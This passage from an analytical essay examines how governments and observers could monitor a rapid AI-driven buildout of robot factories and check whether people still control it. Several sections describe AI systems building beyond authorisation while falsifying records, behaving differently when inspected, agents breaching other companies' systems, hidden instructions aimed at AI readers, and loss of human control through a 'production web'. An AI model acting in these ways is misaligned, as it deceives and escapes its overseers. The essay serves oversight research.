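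Robot factories would probably score low on distinguishability. The scale has four parts:

| What Vaynman and Volpe consider | Robot factories |
|---|---|
| Physical properties | A humanoid that carries boxes can carry ammunition |
| How developers make it | Military and civilian robots can share motors, gears and assembly lines |
| Where and how people use it | Robots on an army base would stand out, but only after leaving the factory |
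| Speed of conversion | New software and some added equipment might be enough |

Integration is still fairly low, because most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, but it would rise as a buildout succeeded. In ten years, an inspector counting robots in a shipyard might also see a half-built submarine. Robots could therefore start out somewhere near nuclear technology and move into the dead zone as they spread. Access would then be easiest to negotiate before there was much to inspect.

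An agreement could avoid some of this by counting all robots, whatever their use. Inspectors inside a plant can easily tell a humanoid from a washing machine, so distinguishability would matter much less. They could also visit only the factories that make robots and their main parts, which should hold fewer military secrets than the places that use the robots. This would work less well for a company that makes robots and weapons in the same factory.

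Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies both theories to AI computing and suggests a similarly modest aim. Rival governments that won't accept limits might still agree to warn each other of large training runs. But he thinks better technology could make even that agreement harder to negotiate. Software that finds violations in harmless-looking data can also find other secrets, so a government may respond to better monitoring by sharing less. A robot maker's monthly electricity and parts figures could reveal how fast it was cutting costs, or how quickly its government could equip an army.

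Engineers also cannot settle how much checking is enough. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed the inspections.

### Let sensors choose the visits

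Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose an inspection system for AI in which data mostly determine where inspectors go. The proposal came out of an April 2026 workshop, was published through Uppsala University, and draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. Agreements between two countries nearly always relied on the countries' own inspectors. Agreements among many countries used an international organisation's inspectors about half the time, and those inspectors used remote monitoring much more.

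The proposed organisation would continuously collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and the use of cloud computing, as well as any data that companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and any site when the data looked odd or a member government asked. Some anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, so the organisation would not have to depend on governments to accuse each other, which they have tended not to do when the suspect has a powerful ally.

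The automatic trigger is the most useful idea here for robot factories, but the proposed data would be much worse at finding them. Chip export data might not cover the small computers inside robots. A factory making 10,000 humanoids a year may use less than 3 megawatts, like many other factories. If a country had 10,000 factories of about that size and the trigger wrongly selected 5 per cent of them each year, inspectors would make 500 needless visits a year, twice as many as the OPCW makes to the chemical industry worldwide.

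Purchases of parts and materials would be better triggers for inspections. Inspectors could visit any company whose purchases of precision gears had doubled in a year, or that had bought more magnets than its declared output required. Suppliers' records would show these purchases, so the organisation would need access to those records as well as to the grid. A company that made its own gears would avoid the first trigger, but its magnet purchases might still prompt an inspection.

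Factory inspectors could be easier to recruit than AI inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues worry that an inspector earning $80,000 to $130,000 a year could make $500,000 or more at an AI company. Production engineers can count robots and time assembly lines, and their pay is usually much closer to an inspector's.

### What private observers may look at

Researchers and journalists have no right to enter factories, so they depend on images, public records and people willing to talk. Companies can restrict access to records and sources. Developers of American data centres have often had local officials sign confidentiality agreements, sometimes before revealing who would use the site. A robot maker could ask the same of officials, builders and suppliers. Building permits may still become public, but often only after the main decisions have been made.

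Governments can restrict satellite images. Pabian recounts that by 1990 researchers expected commercial satellites to cause arguments over censorship and "shutter control", the power to stop a satellite company from taking or selling pictures of a place. American companies need a government licence to operate imaging satellites, and to protect national security the government can limit what they collect or sell. A law from the 1990s restricts how detailed American companies' images of Israel can be. Regulators relaxed the limit from two metres to 40 centimetres in 2020, partly because foreign companies were selling sharper pictures.

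In March 2025 the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images on a government platform run by Maxar, now called Vantor. Ukraine could still buy images elsewhere, and so could a research group studying factories. But a group that relied on one American supplier could suddenly lose access to images of a country, probably during a crisis, when people would most want to know what was being built there.

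Some people will object to the monitoring itself. Baker and colleagues warn that checking compliance with AI rules could expose secrets, hold back innovation and concentrate information and power. They suggest monitoring only very large computing operations and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. For AI chips, this size limit means that monitoring would barely affect ordinary people, because individuals don't own thousands of chips.

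Such a line would be harder to draw for robots. A register of every robot's location and working hours could show when a small workshop was busy or when a disabled person had help at home. Monitoring only plants that make more than 10,000 robots a year would avoid that, but would miss the same production spread across smaller plants. A government could instead ask every robot maker for monthly totals of robots built, sold and kept. It could then track the growth of production without knowing who owned any particular robot.

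## Would the information arrive in time to act?

Even if every robot maker reported its monthly totals, production could multiply while officials checked the figures and argued about them. The amount of growth depends on the doubling time, *T*, and the total delay, *L*, from a change on the ground to a response that takes effect. Capacity doubles once in every period of length *T*, so

growth during the delay = 2^(*L*/*T*)

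During an 18-month delay, capacity that doubles every 12 months grows about 2.8-fold. Capacity that doubles every 6 months grows 8-fold, and capacity that doubles every month grows about 262,000-fold.

A whole economy couldn't keep doubling every month. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* puts the world's current power use at 18 terawatts and the maximum supply from solar panels covering all the land at about 6,000. If power use doubled every month, it would pass that limit within nine months. After 18 months, it would be more than 20 times the power of all the sunlight reaching the Earth, which Forethought puts at 200,000 terawatts.

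An industry that starts small can grow by a larger factor before it reaches physical limits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that chip production could grow about 300,000-fold on Earth. If humanoid production grew 262,000-fold from its 2025 level of 16,000, it would reach about 4 billion a year. Sunlight could supply enough energy for that, but the robots would need about 25 billion planetary reducers a year, and the world now makes about 3 million. Reducer factories and their suppliers would have to grow almost as fast as the robot makers.

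### Where the time goes

The delay is the time it takes to collect the data, work out what they show, persuade others to agree, and act. Automated industry grows during each stage, and that growth compounds from one stage to the next.

Collecting data can be quick. Sentinel-2 satellites pass over most places about every five days, although clouds spoil some images. Monthly US electricity figures come out about two months after the month ends.

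Analysing images often takes longer than obtaining them. Images from May 2026 showed fans running on a new building at Huawei's Horinger data centre, and Epoch AI published its report on the site on 6 November, at least five months later. The researchers may have reached their conclusions well before then.

Agreement can take longer still. After the sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, international investigators took almost seven months to blame the Syrian government. Russia rejected the finding and vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate. The United States publicly accused Russia over its banned missile in 2014 and withdrew from the treaty five years later.

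How quickly a government can act depends mostly on whether it already has the legal powers. China's April 2025 licensing rules for rare earths took effect the day the government announced them. Texas passed its law on large electricity users in June 2025 but did not adopt the connection standards until 15 months later.

Two months for electricity data, five for analysis, seven for agreement and 15 for action add up to 29 months. The cases are largely unrelated, so the total is only an illustration, but it suggests that an 18-month delay isn't especially pessimistic. In 29 months, capacity that doubled every year would grow more than fivefold, and capacity that doubled every six months would grow more than 28-fold.

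Agreeing in advance on what should trigger an inspection would help much more than photographing sites more often. If capacity doubles every six months, photographing a site every day instead of every five days reduces the growth before a response by less than 2 per cent. Cutting the time needed to reach agreement from seven months to one halves that growth.

### The warning that construction gives

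New factories take months or years to build, so an observer who sees the land being cleared has some warning before production starts. Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot factory in China could take as little as six to nine months to build with unlimited money, although new factories there usually take 10 to 12. In most Western countries a comparable project takes two years or more.

If a government needed 18 months to respond after noticing a project, and it noticed a two-year factory project on the first day, it could respond six months before the factory opened. If the factory took only nine months to build, it would already have been running for nine months by the time the government responded.

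Observers can forecast capacity by counting building sites as well as working factories. If capacity doubles every six months and every factory takes nine months to build, the sites already under construction will raise capacity to 2.8 times its present level within nine months. An observer who counted only working factories would miss almost two-thirds of that future capacity. The forecast covers the first nine months of an 18-month delay, so the unobserved growth falls from 8-fold to 2.8-fold.

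Data centres already grow at about this pace. Epoch AI finds that the record for power capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity every seven months since August 2024. The shortest time to reach one gigawatt in Epoch AI's list is 12 months, which xAI projected for its Colossus 2 site. That is longer than either doubling time, so the next record holders are usually already visible as building sites.

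The opening dates are less certain. Epoch AI gives the earliest date by which it expects a site to reach each stage, and it gets its information irregularly, from company filings and new images. Khazna's data centre in Ajman was delayed by more than a year.

Some growth gives much less warning. Retooling an American car plant takes 6 to 10 months, and most of the work happens indoors. Factories can also increase output by running longer hours, which requires no construction.

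### The time that a small start buys

Ten doublings increase production about a thousandfold. That takes ten years if production doubles every year, five years if it doubles every six months and ten months if it doubles every month. After a thousandfold increase, humanoid robot production would be about 16 million a year.

How much of that time is useful depends on when people start paying attention:

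time left = *T* × log₂(level that matters ÷ level at which people notice)

Suppose a government notices when production reaches 100,000 humanoids a year and wants to respond before it reaches 10 million. That is a hundredfold increase, or about 6.6 doublings. With an 18-month delay, the government can respond in time if production takes more than about 2.7 months to double. If it notices only at one million a year, the doubling time has to be longer than about 5.4 months. The 10 million threshold is arbitrary, but whatever the threshold, starting to count while the industry is small gives the government more time to respond.

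The industry might not stay small for long. In Binder's model of the transition, robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years, while electricity generation takes about four years to double. If robot production grew a thousandfold in those four years, it would double about ten times, or once every five months. A government that watched only the total size of the economy would see one doubling over the same period.

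### Wartime factories and recent robots

If AI spreads slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, ordinary statistics could keep up. The fastest industrial expansions of the past help test this. Denain and Rivière collected cases in which demand for a complicated product suddenly jumped. The last column of the table converts the later growth rates into doubling times.

| Product | Yearly growth before the jump | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
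|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 13 months |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65-fold | 5 months |
| First-person-view drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 30 months |
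| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7-fold | 16 months |

Human workers, without AI, have doubled the output of some complicated machines in well under a year. Annual statistics would have come far too late to track American tank production. The American government didn't need the statistics, because it was ordering the tanks and could count deliveries. An outsider would have found it much harder to measure production, as the Allies did with German tanks.

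Wartime growth may overstate how fast industry could grow in a commercial boom, because governments took over whole industries and turned car factories into arms factories. But it may also understate that speed, since robots that could replace much of the world's manual labour would be worth far more than tanks. Denain and Rivière apply the same kind of acceleration to robots and get doubling times of 5 to 8 months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for robotic arms, drones and wheeled robots.

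For robots, the answer depends on the type. Production of robotic arms doubles about every eight years, which is slow enough for annual statistics to track. Production of humanoids has recently been doubling every six months, about as fast as American wartime tank production, and production of quadrupeds every ten months, faster than half of the wartime cases.

This doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because armies already knew how to use more tanks, while most buyers of humanoids are still experimenting with them. But slow adoption doesn't guarantee slow production, because factories could build a great many robots before customers work out how to use them. Yearly figures would be late in showing that increase.

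### The case for doubling in less than a year

The estimate that an automated economy could double in about a year assumes today's production methods. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* examines how much faster such an economy could grow using only methods that exist or have existed.

The first change is to remove everything that factories need only because people work there, such as offices, drivers' cabs and payroll systems. Doing this and building as fast as the best current examples brings the doubling time to between nine and ten months. Running average plants as well as the best ones would help a little. So would building cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because an economy that doubled every year would grow a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine. Robots and computing would cost only about 8 per cent of a human wage, so it would pay to use more labour and less equipment.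 Together, these changes bring the doubling time to about six and a half months.

Older methods could shorten it further. A steel mill in 1947 used more workers and less machinery than one in 2017, which would be an advantage if labour were almost free. Choosing the cheapest method for each comparable product from five sets of American tables between 1947 and 2017 gives about four and a half to five months. The central estimate is four to eight months. The step with the best support is removing what only people need, while the savings from cheaper machines are much less certain.

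Construction becomes a bigger obstacle as growth speeds up. In a simple version of the model, let *r* be the rate at which machines could produce new machines if there were no waiting, and *d* the average wait before new equipment starts work. The actual growth rate, *g*, is then

*g* = *r* × e^(−*gd*)

If the wait *d* is three months, an economy that would otherwise double every 12 months takes 14, and one that would otherwise double every month takes about 2.4. A factory that takes six months to build causes an average wait of about three months, because the builders use the materials gradually (*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*).

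Davidson and Hadshar argue that growth could eventually become much faster, with robots doubling in weeks or days. Their argument relies on robots becoming cheaper to make as manufacturers gain experience. In other industries, costs have usually halved after one to ten doublings of production, and they expect robot costs to halve after one to five. Each time the cost halves, the same factories can make twice as many robots, so the doubling time halves too.

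The amount of warning depends heavily on how many doublings it takes for the doubling time to halve. Suppose the number of robots initially doubles every 12 months. If the doubling time halves after every three doublings, it would take more than five and a half years, and a 4,000-fold increase, before the number doubled in less than a month. If the doubling time halves after every doubling, growth would reach that rate in less than two years, after a 16-fold increase. An 18-month delay would then allow fourfold growth, compared with the 2.8-fold growth that the basic formula gives for a constant 12-month doubling time.

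Davidson and Hadshar also check whether the Earth would fill up with robots first. They estimate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoids, about a billion times the number built so far. Extending the cost trends that far gives final doubling times of a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on the trend. A range this wide mostly shows that extending a trend through a billionfold increase is unreliable.

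Davidson and Hadshar's other evidence comes from animals with brains. They chose these because bacteria, which can double in hours, may be too simple to build anything complicated. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. This shows that complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but not that anything which copies itself that fast could also make steel, turbines and computer chips.

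Energy sets a firmer limit on how fast industry can grow. A solar panel's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce as much energy as was used to make it. An economy that runs on such panels needs at least about 0.7 times that long to double. The payback time for present panels is about a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* designs a much lighter system out of thin plastic film that has to last only a year. After including the factories, the power lines and the delays between them, it finds that this system could double in ten days to a month.

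That limit applies only to energy production, and the design depends on solar materials that nobody yet uses on a large scale. Robots and chips need longer supply chains and could easily be slower. Doubling in a few days would probably require nanotechnology that works without moving power or materials over long distances. An engineer who commented on *Part 3* was more optimistic and calculated that machines one-fifth the normal size could double in about five weeks, because most industrial processes run faster at smaller scales.

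The economists Jones and Tonetti raise a more general objection in a preliminary paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026). They argue that "weak links" restrain explosive growth. These are tasks that improve slowly and hold back everything that depends on them. For example, a thousand times as many robot arms would be of little use without enough controllers to run them. A forum user who shared Forethought's interview with Binder wrote that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is.

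Doubling in four to eight months therefore has reasonable support if full automation arrives. Doubling in weeks would require technology that nobody has yet built at scale, and doubling in days is speculation. Most official statistics would be too slow to track even a doubling every eight months.

### When each source falls too far behind

A figure that is more than one doubling out of date is less than half the true value, which is a reasonable point at which to stop relying on it. Figures also keep aging after publication, because people have to use each one until the next appears. The federation's robot total for 2025 came out in September 2026, when the installations it counted were on average 15 months old. They will be 27 months old when the next total is due. Once the doubling time falls below 27 months, the latest total will sometimes be less than half the true figure.

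The table applies this rule to each source. The ages are approximate and are measured from the middle of the period the data cover.

| Source | Age when it comes out | Stops being useful when the doubling time falls below | Growth missed by then if capacity doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A factory's own electricity meter | 1 day | 2 days | Under 1% |
| Sentinel-2 images of construction | A few days | 2 weeks | 3% |
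| US monthly electricity sales | 2.5 months | 3.5 months | 22% |
| Quarterly reports from gear and chip makers | 3 months | 6 months | 41% |
| Regional searches that use yearly images | 6 months | 18 months | 2.8-fold |
| Annual robot statistics | 15 months | 27 months | 4.8-fold |
| US four-yearly survey of factories' energy use | 2.5 years | 6.5 years | 90-fold |
| Detailed US input-output tables for 2017 | Several years | More than 9 years | More than 500-fold |

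Factory meter readings and Sentinel-2 satellite images are the two quickest sources, but also the most limited. Outsiders rarely see the meter readings, and the images can show a new roof but not what is under it.

Old figures remain useful while growth is steady, because an analyst who knows the doubling time can scale them up. If the growth rate changes, those estimates will be wrong. Suppose that in January 2027, sales of robotic arms, which now double every eight years, began to double every year. On the present timetable, the first annual total to reflect the change would come out in September 2028, by which time sales would have more than tripled.

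Fast growth is at least easier for observers to distinguish from normal variation. If a plant's electricity use doubles every six months, it grows by about 12 per cent in a single month, which would stand out even if use normally varied by 5 per cent from month to month. If use doubles every eight years, it takes about seven months to grow by 5 per cent.

If capacity doubled every six months, monthly electricity data and satellite images would be recent enough to act on, and quarterly reports would be borderline. If it doubled every month, only satellite images and direct readings from factories would be recent enough. At that rate, slow decisions would be a bigger problem than old data, because a government that took only six months to agree and act would face 64 times as much capacity as it had first seen.

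At that speed, governments would need to decide how to respond before the growth began. They could, for example, require a permit for each new robot factory before construction starts. A slow official would then delay the factory rather than the government's response. Retooled plants and longer working hours would need separate rules. The officials issuing permits would also need to understand what they were approving and still be able to refuse.

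## Could observers tell whether people still direct the growth?

Two robot factories with the same layout could each use 3 megawatts, receive the same gears and ship 10,000 humanoids a year. At one, the manager decides how many robots to make and has twice refused to expand. At the other, an AI system decides and the manager signs whatever it proposes. Satellite images, electricity meters, customs records and a count of robots leaving the gate would give identical results for both.

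Measuring capacity doesn't show whether people still decide what is built and can stop it. They could lose that control in at least three ways. An AI system could build against its owners' instructions. Owners could approve plans they no longer understand. Or firms and states could keep expanding because their rivals would overtake them if they stopped, even if every machine followed its instructions and every director understood the plans.

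### Who is using the building?

Epoch AI, which studies data centres, already faces a simpler version of this problem because secret rental deals can keep it from learning who uses a site. When 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* covered the project in 2025, Epoch AI described these deals on its website as "sometimes" secret, and it now describes them as "often" secret. One changed word is slight evidence of how common secrecy is, but the researchers had studied many more sites in between.

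The data centre in Abilene, Texas, is an easy case because the companies involved are known. Crusoe built it, Oracle rents out the computing and OpenAI uses it. Even so, different companies direct the buildings and the work inside them. Control of a robot factory could be split in a similar way if a contract manufacturer ran it for a customer whose AI system placed the orders.

### Owners and signatures

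Permit applications often name a site's owner, but the owner may be a company set up for that one project. To find the people who ultimately own or control that company, an observer needs a register of beneficial owners.

Access to these registers varies a great deal:

- **Britain:** Anyone can look up who holds more than a quarter of a company's shares or votes, or controls it in some other way. In November 2025 the government began requiring these people to verify their identities.
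- **European Union:** The EU's highest court ended general public access in 2022. Under newer rules, which member states had to adopt by July 2026, journalists and researchers can get access for work connected with money laundering and related crimes. Someone counting robot factories might not qualify.
- **United States:** Since March 2025 the Treasury has exempted American companies from reporting their owners to its register.
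- **China:** Companies have had to file this information since November 2024. Officials and banks can consult it, but the public can't.

Even a complete register would only show who has the right to decide. If a retired founder held 60 per cent of the votes, her entry would be correct whether she studied every plan or hadn't read one in years. A large listed company may have no shareholder above the threshold.

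Signatures are more direct evidence of human decisions. In the United States, a responsible official has to certify the application for a major air-pollution permit, so the application for a factory with its own large gas turbines should name at least one person. Purchase orders are less useful because nearly every American state has adopted a law under which two computer programs can form a contract without any person reviewing it, so even a large order can be valid without anyone at either company knowing about it.

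No major economy appears to require companies to mark orders placed by AI agents. In February 2026 the American standards agency NIST published a non-binding concept paper on how organisations could identify their AI agents, limit what the agents may do and record their actions. Auditors would find such records very useful, especially if they linked each order to the person who authorised the agent.

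Liability rules are further along. In California since January 2026, a company sued over harm involving an AI system can't argue in its defense that the AI acted autonomously if it developed, modified or used the system. The EU's new product liability rules explicitly cover software, including AI, and apply to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. The European Commission also proposed a separate law on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

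These rules give owners a reason to watch their machines, but they don't show that anyone does, because a court can hold a company responsible for a decision that no person in it made. The rules also depend on somebody suffering harm, so an extra factory that nobody asked for and that harmed nobody might never lead to a claim.

### When an AI system ignores its instructions

The owner of an AI system is best placed to notice it building without permission, because the owner knows what it was told to build. If a company authorised 10,000 humanoid robots with six planetary reducers each, its suppliers should have delivered about 60,000 reducers. If they delivered 75,000, the extra 15,000 need explaining, since they would be enough for 2,500 more robots.

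This check works only if the AI system doesn't control all the records. A system that ordered the parts and kept the accounts could make its orders and accounts agree. The owner would need to compare them with the suppliers' invoices, the bank's records and a physical count. An outsider who found the extra robots couldn't tell whether the AI had disobeyed or the owner had quietly approved them, but could ask the owner.

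Two incidents in 2026 give some idea of how quickly a developer notices when its own software agents act outside their instructions. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its agents were probably responsible. In the other incident, in June, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August, at least a month later.

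These cases are weak evidence about factories. An agent can enter a computer system in minutes, while a factory needs land, deliveries and months of work, so many more people could notice it, and detection might come sooner relative to the project's length. But an AI system that ordered a production line along with a company's normal purchases might look much less suspicious than one that broke into another company's computers, because each purchase could be legal and of a kind the company made every week. We also can't infer from two detected incidents how many others went undetected or how long a typical one lasts.

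Hugging Face disclosed the breach of its systems before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. This suggests that suppliers, neighbours and customers might notice an unauthorised factory before its owner did, though they would need somewhere to report it.

### The production web

People could also lose control without any break-in or disobedience. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes how this might happen in an imagined history of the production web.

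The scenario begins with software that analyzes a company's finances and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can do nearly all their work. Companies without it fall behind, so they adopt it too. The most automated companies negotiate fastest, which makes them one another's best trading partners. Before long, automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities are trading with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they no longer need supplies from anyone else. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers at most of these companies, who leave with generous payments.

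Oversight fails as automated industry grows. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them content. Goods are so cheap that it is hard to prove harm in court. By the time people agree that something is wrong, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to daily life to shut down.

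Critch also tells a version with better monitoring. Some banks automate and keep up with the companies' transactions, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and why. But some countries offer looser rules, attract the companies and boom, and stricter countries either relax their rules or lose influence. This version is more worrying because the ending is the same despite the better information.

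Critch tells several versions of the story to show that competitive pressure drives the outcome, whichever company or AI system takes each step. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, who will still get there if someone else takes the lead or one person wanders off. Similarly, if one automated company were closed, its customers would go to the next one. The story is an illustration and includes no estimate of how strong the pressure would be.

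### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the need for human work does more than voting, strikes and boycotts to make economies and governments serve people. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and about 60 per cent pays for labour. Companies have to make what people want because people have most of the money, which they have mainly because companies need their work.

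If AI systems did the work, wages would shrink as a share of the economy and consumers would have less influence over what companies made. Companies that carefully checked their AI systems' decisions would be slower than companies that didn't. People would also have less reason to learn skills that machines were about to take over, and employers would have less reason to train them. After ten years of this, a company might have nobody left who could judge the design of a factory, which could explain how owners come to approve plans they don't understand.

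Governments could try to correct this by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would only move the problem, because citizens would rely for their income on a government that no longer relied on their taxes. The usual statistics might not show people losing influence over the economy, because GDP could still grow quickly as it happened.

### How critics have replied

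Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, is not convinced that everyone would lose control. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes, he points out that people who lost their wages could still own companies and land. AI systems could invest for them, and governments could tax what those systems earned. Only a few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies. Truthful AI advisers would warn them before they lost power, and a group that small could probably agree on a response.

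Davidson's argument depends heavily on alignment, which here means that AI systems do what the people in charge of them want. He thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either involve misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. He guesses that aligned AI leaving every human powerless is ten times less likely than those outcomes. He also thinks that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent.

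If Davidson is right, observers might find that people still direct the growth, but only in the very narrow sense that a few owners, perhaps ten, control it and everyone else does not. A register of owners would be more useful in that scenario than in Critch's, because the people listed would actually be in charge.

Ownership may be less secure than Davidson expects. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who held a strong position at the start of the Industrial Revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Truthful advisers also help only if people listen to them. Davidson himself imagines a world in which most people choose AI systems that play down the danger, and these people dismiss warnings from the minority who use more honest systems.

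Jedlička (2026) raises a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that makes matters worse but omit the feedback that would slow it down. In his view, a society sliding towards catastrophe would produce organised opposition and probably serious conflict, perhaps before the technology had arrived. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that an invention opens a door and people decide whether to go through it.

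Jedlička's historical comparisons suggest that observers could count refused permits, strikes and cancelled projects. These are evidence that people can still say no, at least if the refusals last. The comparisons can't show that resistance would succeed, and Jedlička presents them mainly as illustrations. If Critch's story is right, the refusals won't last, because a company refused in one place will build in another. Binder expects the same, and thinks that both companies and countries would reinvest most of their output to keep up with their rivals. An observer could follow refused projects to see how many reappear across a border, and whether the first government then relaxes its rules.

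### How much caution costs

The strength of the competitive pressure depends partly on how much growth a careful company gives up. Suppose a company's rivals double their number of factories every 12 months. The company would grow just as fast, but its people take extra time to review each new plant before it starts work. The table uses the simple model of construction delays from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* to compare the company with its rivals after the rivals have doubled ten times. The last row repeats the calculation for an industry that doubles every month.

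| Rivals' doubling time | Human review of each plant | The careful company's size, compared with a rival's |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 weeks | 84% |
| 12 months | 3 months | 38% |
| 1 month | 2 weeks | 22% |

If the industry doubles every year, a company that spends two weeks on careful reading loses only 16 per cent of its relative size over a decade. A company could probably survive that, and a government could remove the disadvantage by requiring the same review of everyone. A company that paused for two years would fall much further behind, to a quarter of its rivals' size. If the industry doubled every month, even the two-week review would be a serious handicap.

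This calculation includes only one review per plant. In Critch's story, the automated companies also gain from faster negotiations, and a slow company might lose all its customers. But based on this calculation, competition probably wouldn't force owners to stop reading plans as soon as growth sped up. If owners had already stopped when the industry was doubling once a year, the cause might be boredom or a lack of expertise, which are easier to fix than competitive pressure.

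### Auditing how people decide

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. They also suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. Nobody yet collects such figures across an economy, and the share of decisions would be hard to define, because a company can record a ten-second approval as a human decision. Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish useful assistance from lost influence as an open research question.

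Auditors could start by measuring how long people spend on each decision. A manager who approves 240 purchase orders in an eight-hour day spends two minutes on each. That may be enough for a box of screws but not for a new production line. The share of plans that managers reject is less informative, because a manager who studies every plan carefully might still approve them all if they were good.

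A better test is to plant mistakes. An auditor could slip 20 flawed plans, such as an order for twice as many machines as the building can hold, in among the real ones. A manager who caught 16 of them would evidently be reading the plans, and one who caught two would not. The auditor would have to withdraw the flawed plans before anyone acted on them, and make sure the manager wasn't asking another AI system to find the mistakes.

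Managers can direct a company without being able to catch every mistake, just as an energy minister can decide whether to build a power station without being able to check its wiring. Auditors would therefore also need to ask managers what a plan is for and what would make them refuse it. The most useful evidence would be a record of past refusals and what happened next. For example, if a manager refused a factory but approved it a week later when the AI system resubmitted it as three smaller projects, the refusal didn't achieve much.

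Board minutes could help to identify competitive pressure. They might show that directors understood a plan and disliked it, but approved it because a rival was expanding. Training would help directors who can't follow a plan, but these directors would need an agreement with their rivals. Outsiders would rarely see the minutes, so a government would have to give auditors a legal right to them.

### Can anyone stop the plant?

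Industrial machines commonly have emergency stop buttons, which let a person cut the power to a robot arm but aren't evidence that anyone can stop a company from building more robots.

In a more realistic test, someone the company had named in advance would order the plant, without warning, to stop production and stop ordering parts. Inspectors would time the shutdown and check the electricity meter to confirm that the machines were idle. They would then keep the plant closed for a week, which would reduce its yearly output by about 2 per cent. During that week they would watch for attempts to restart the line, new orders to suppliers and extra production at the company's other plants.

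An unannounced shutdown test is more informative because an AI system that expected one might obey only while the inspectors were there. Even a genuine pass shows only that people can stop the plant when they choose to. Managers who don't understand the company's plans may not know when they should.

Observers can sometimes see from outside that construction has stopped. Epoch AI found that Microsoft had paused the second phase of its Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin in January 2025. If a robot company said it had stopped expanding, images of its building sites could help check the claim. The images wouldn't show whether a person had decided to stop or the company had run out of electrical transformers.

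Stopping one factory is also far easier than stopping an industry. In one of Critch's versions, people ask their governments to shut down the production web, but the governments can't do it without fighting both the companies and the people who depend on them. Testing directly whether a government could stop the industry would cut off goods that people need. Officials could instead estimate how long hospitals, farms and water companies could run without the automated plants, using their stocks of spare parts and the output of other suppliers. A country with a year's supplies could shut the plants down, but one with three days' supplies probably couldn't. A full test would cause the least disruption while the industry was still small.

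### Letting AI read the evidence

All of this would produce many documents and images. If the number of sites doubled every year, an agency that needed 100 analysts at the start would need 1,600 four years later, unless it checked less or automated some of the work. Epoch AI already uses AI tools to find permit databases and search them for documents about a data centre, though its researchers still do some of the searching and checking by hand. The same tools could compare thousands of purchase orders with delivery records, or translate permits written in languages the analysts don't speak.

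AI tools can misread a blurred number, invent a detail or miss the one relevant page. A company could also hide instructions in a permit application for an AI reader to ignore part of it. Mistakes spread further when the work is automated. A program that mixed up two types of cooling equipment, as Epoch AI's researchers once did at Fairwater, could repeat the error at every similar site in the country.

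Asking several AI systems to check one another helps less than it seems to. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that when similar AI agents share a weakness, they can all reach the same wrong answer with high confidence. Their agreement looks like confirmation to the person supervising them. If three systems each missed 10 per cent of robot factories independently, all three would miss only one factory in a thousand, but if they had learned from the same data and missed the same factories, they would still miss one in ten.

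The problem is worse if the companies use the same AI systems as the monitors. A planning system might propose a factory that no person asked for and describe it as routine maintenance. A copy used by the government might well find that description reasonable.

Independent records offer better protection because a misread satellite image won't change a gear maker's delivery records or a utility's meter readings. When these sources disagree, a person should check the originals, since an AI-written summary may already contain the mistake.

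People should also check some of the sites that the AI system has dismissed. Checking only the sites it has flagged would reveal its false alarms but not its misses. Suppose that it examines 10,000 buildings and reports that none of them makes robots. If people inspect 300 chosen at random and find no robot factory, there could still be nearly 100 among the 10,000. If they inspect 3,000 and find none, there are unlikely to be more than about eight. These figures assume that the inspectors would recognise any robot factory they visited.

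An agency could afford 300 inspections far more easily than 3,000, so it would probably have to accept some uncertainty or use parts purchases to decide where to look more closely. It would also have to keep enough people who can read a permit or a satellite image without AI help. Kulveit and colleagues expect employers to stop paying for skills like these.
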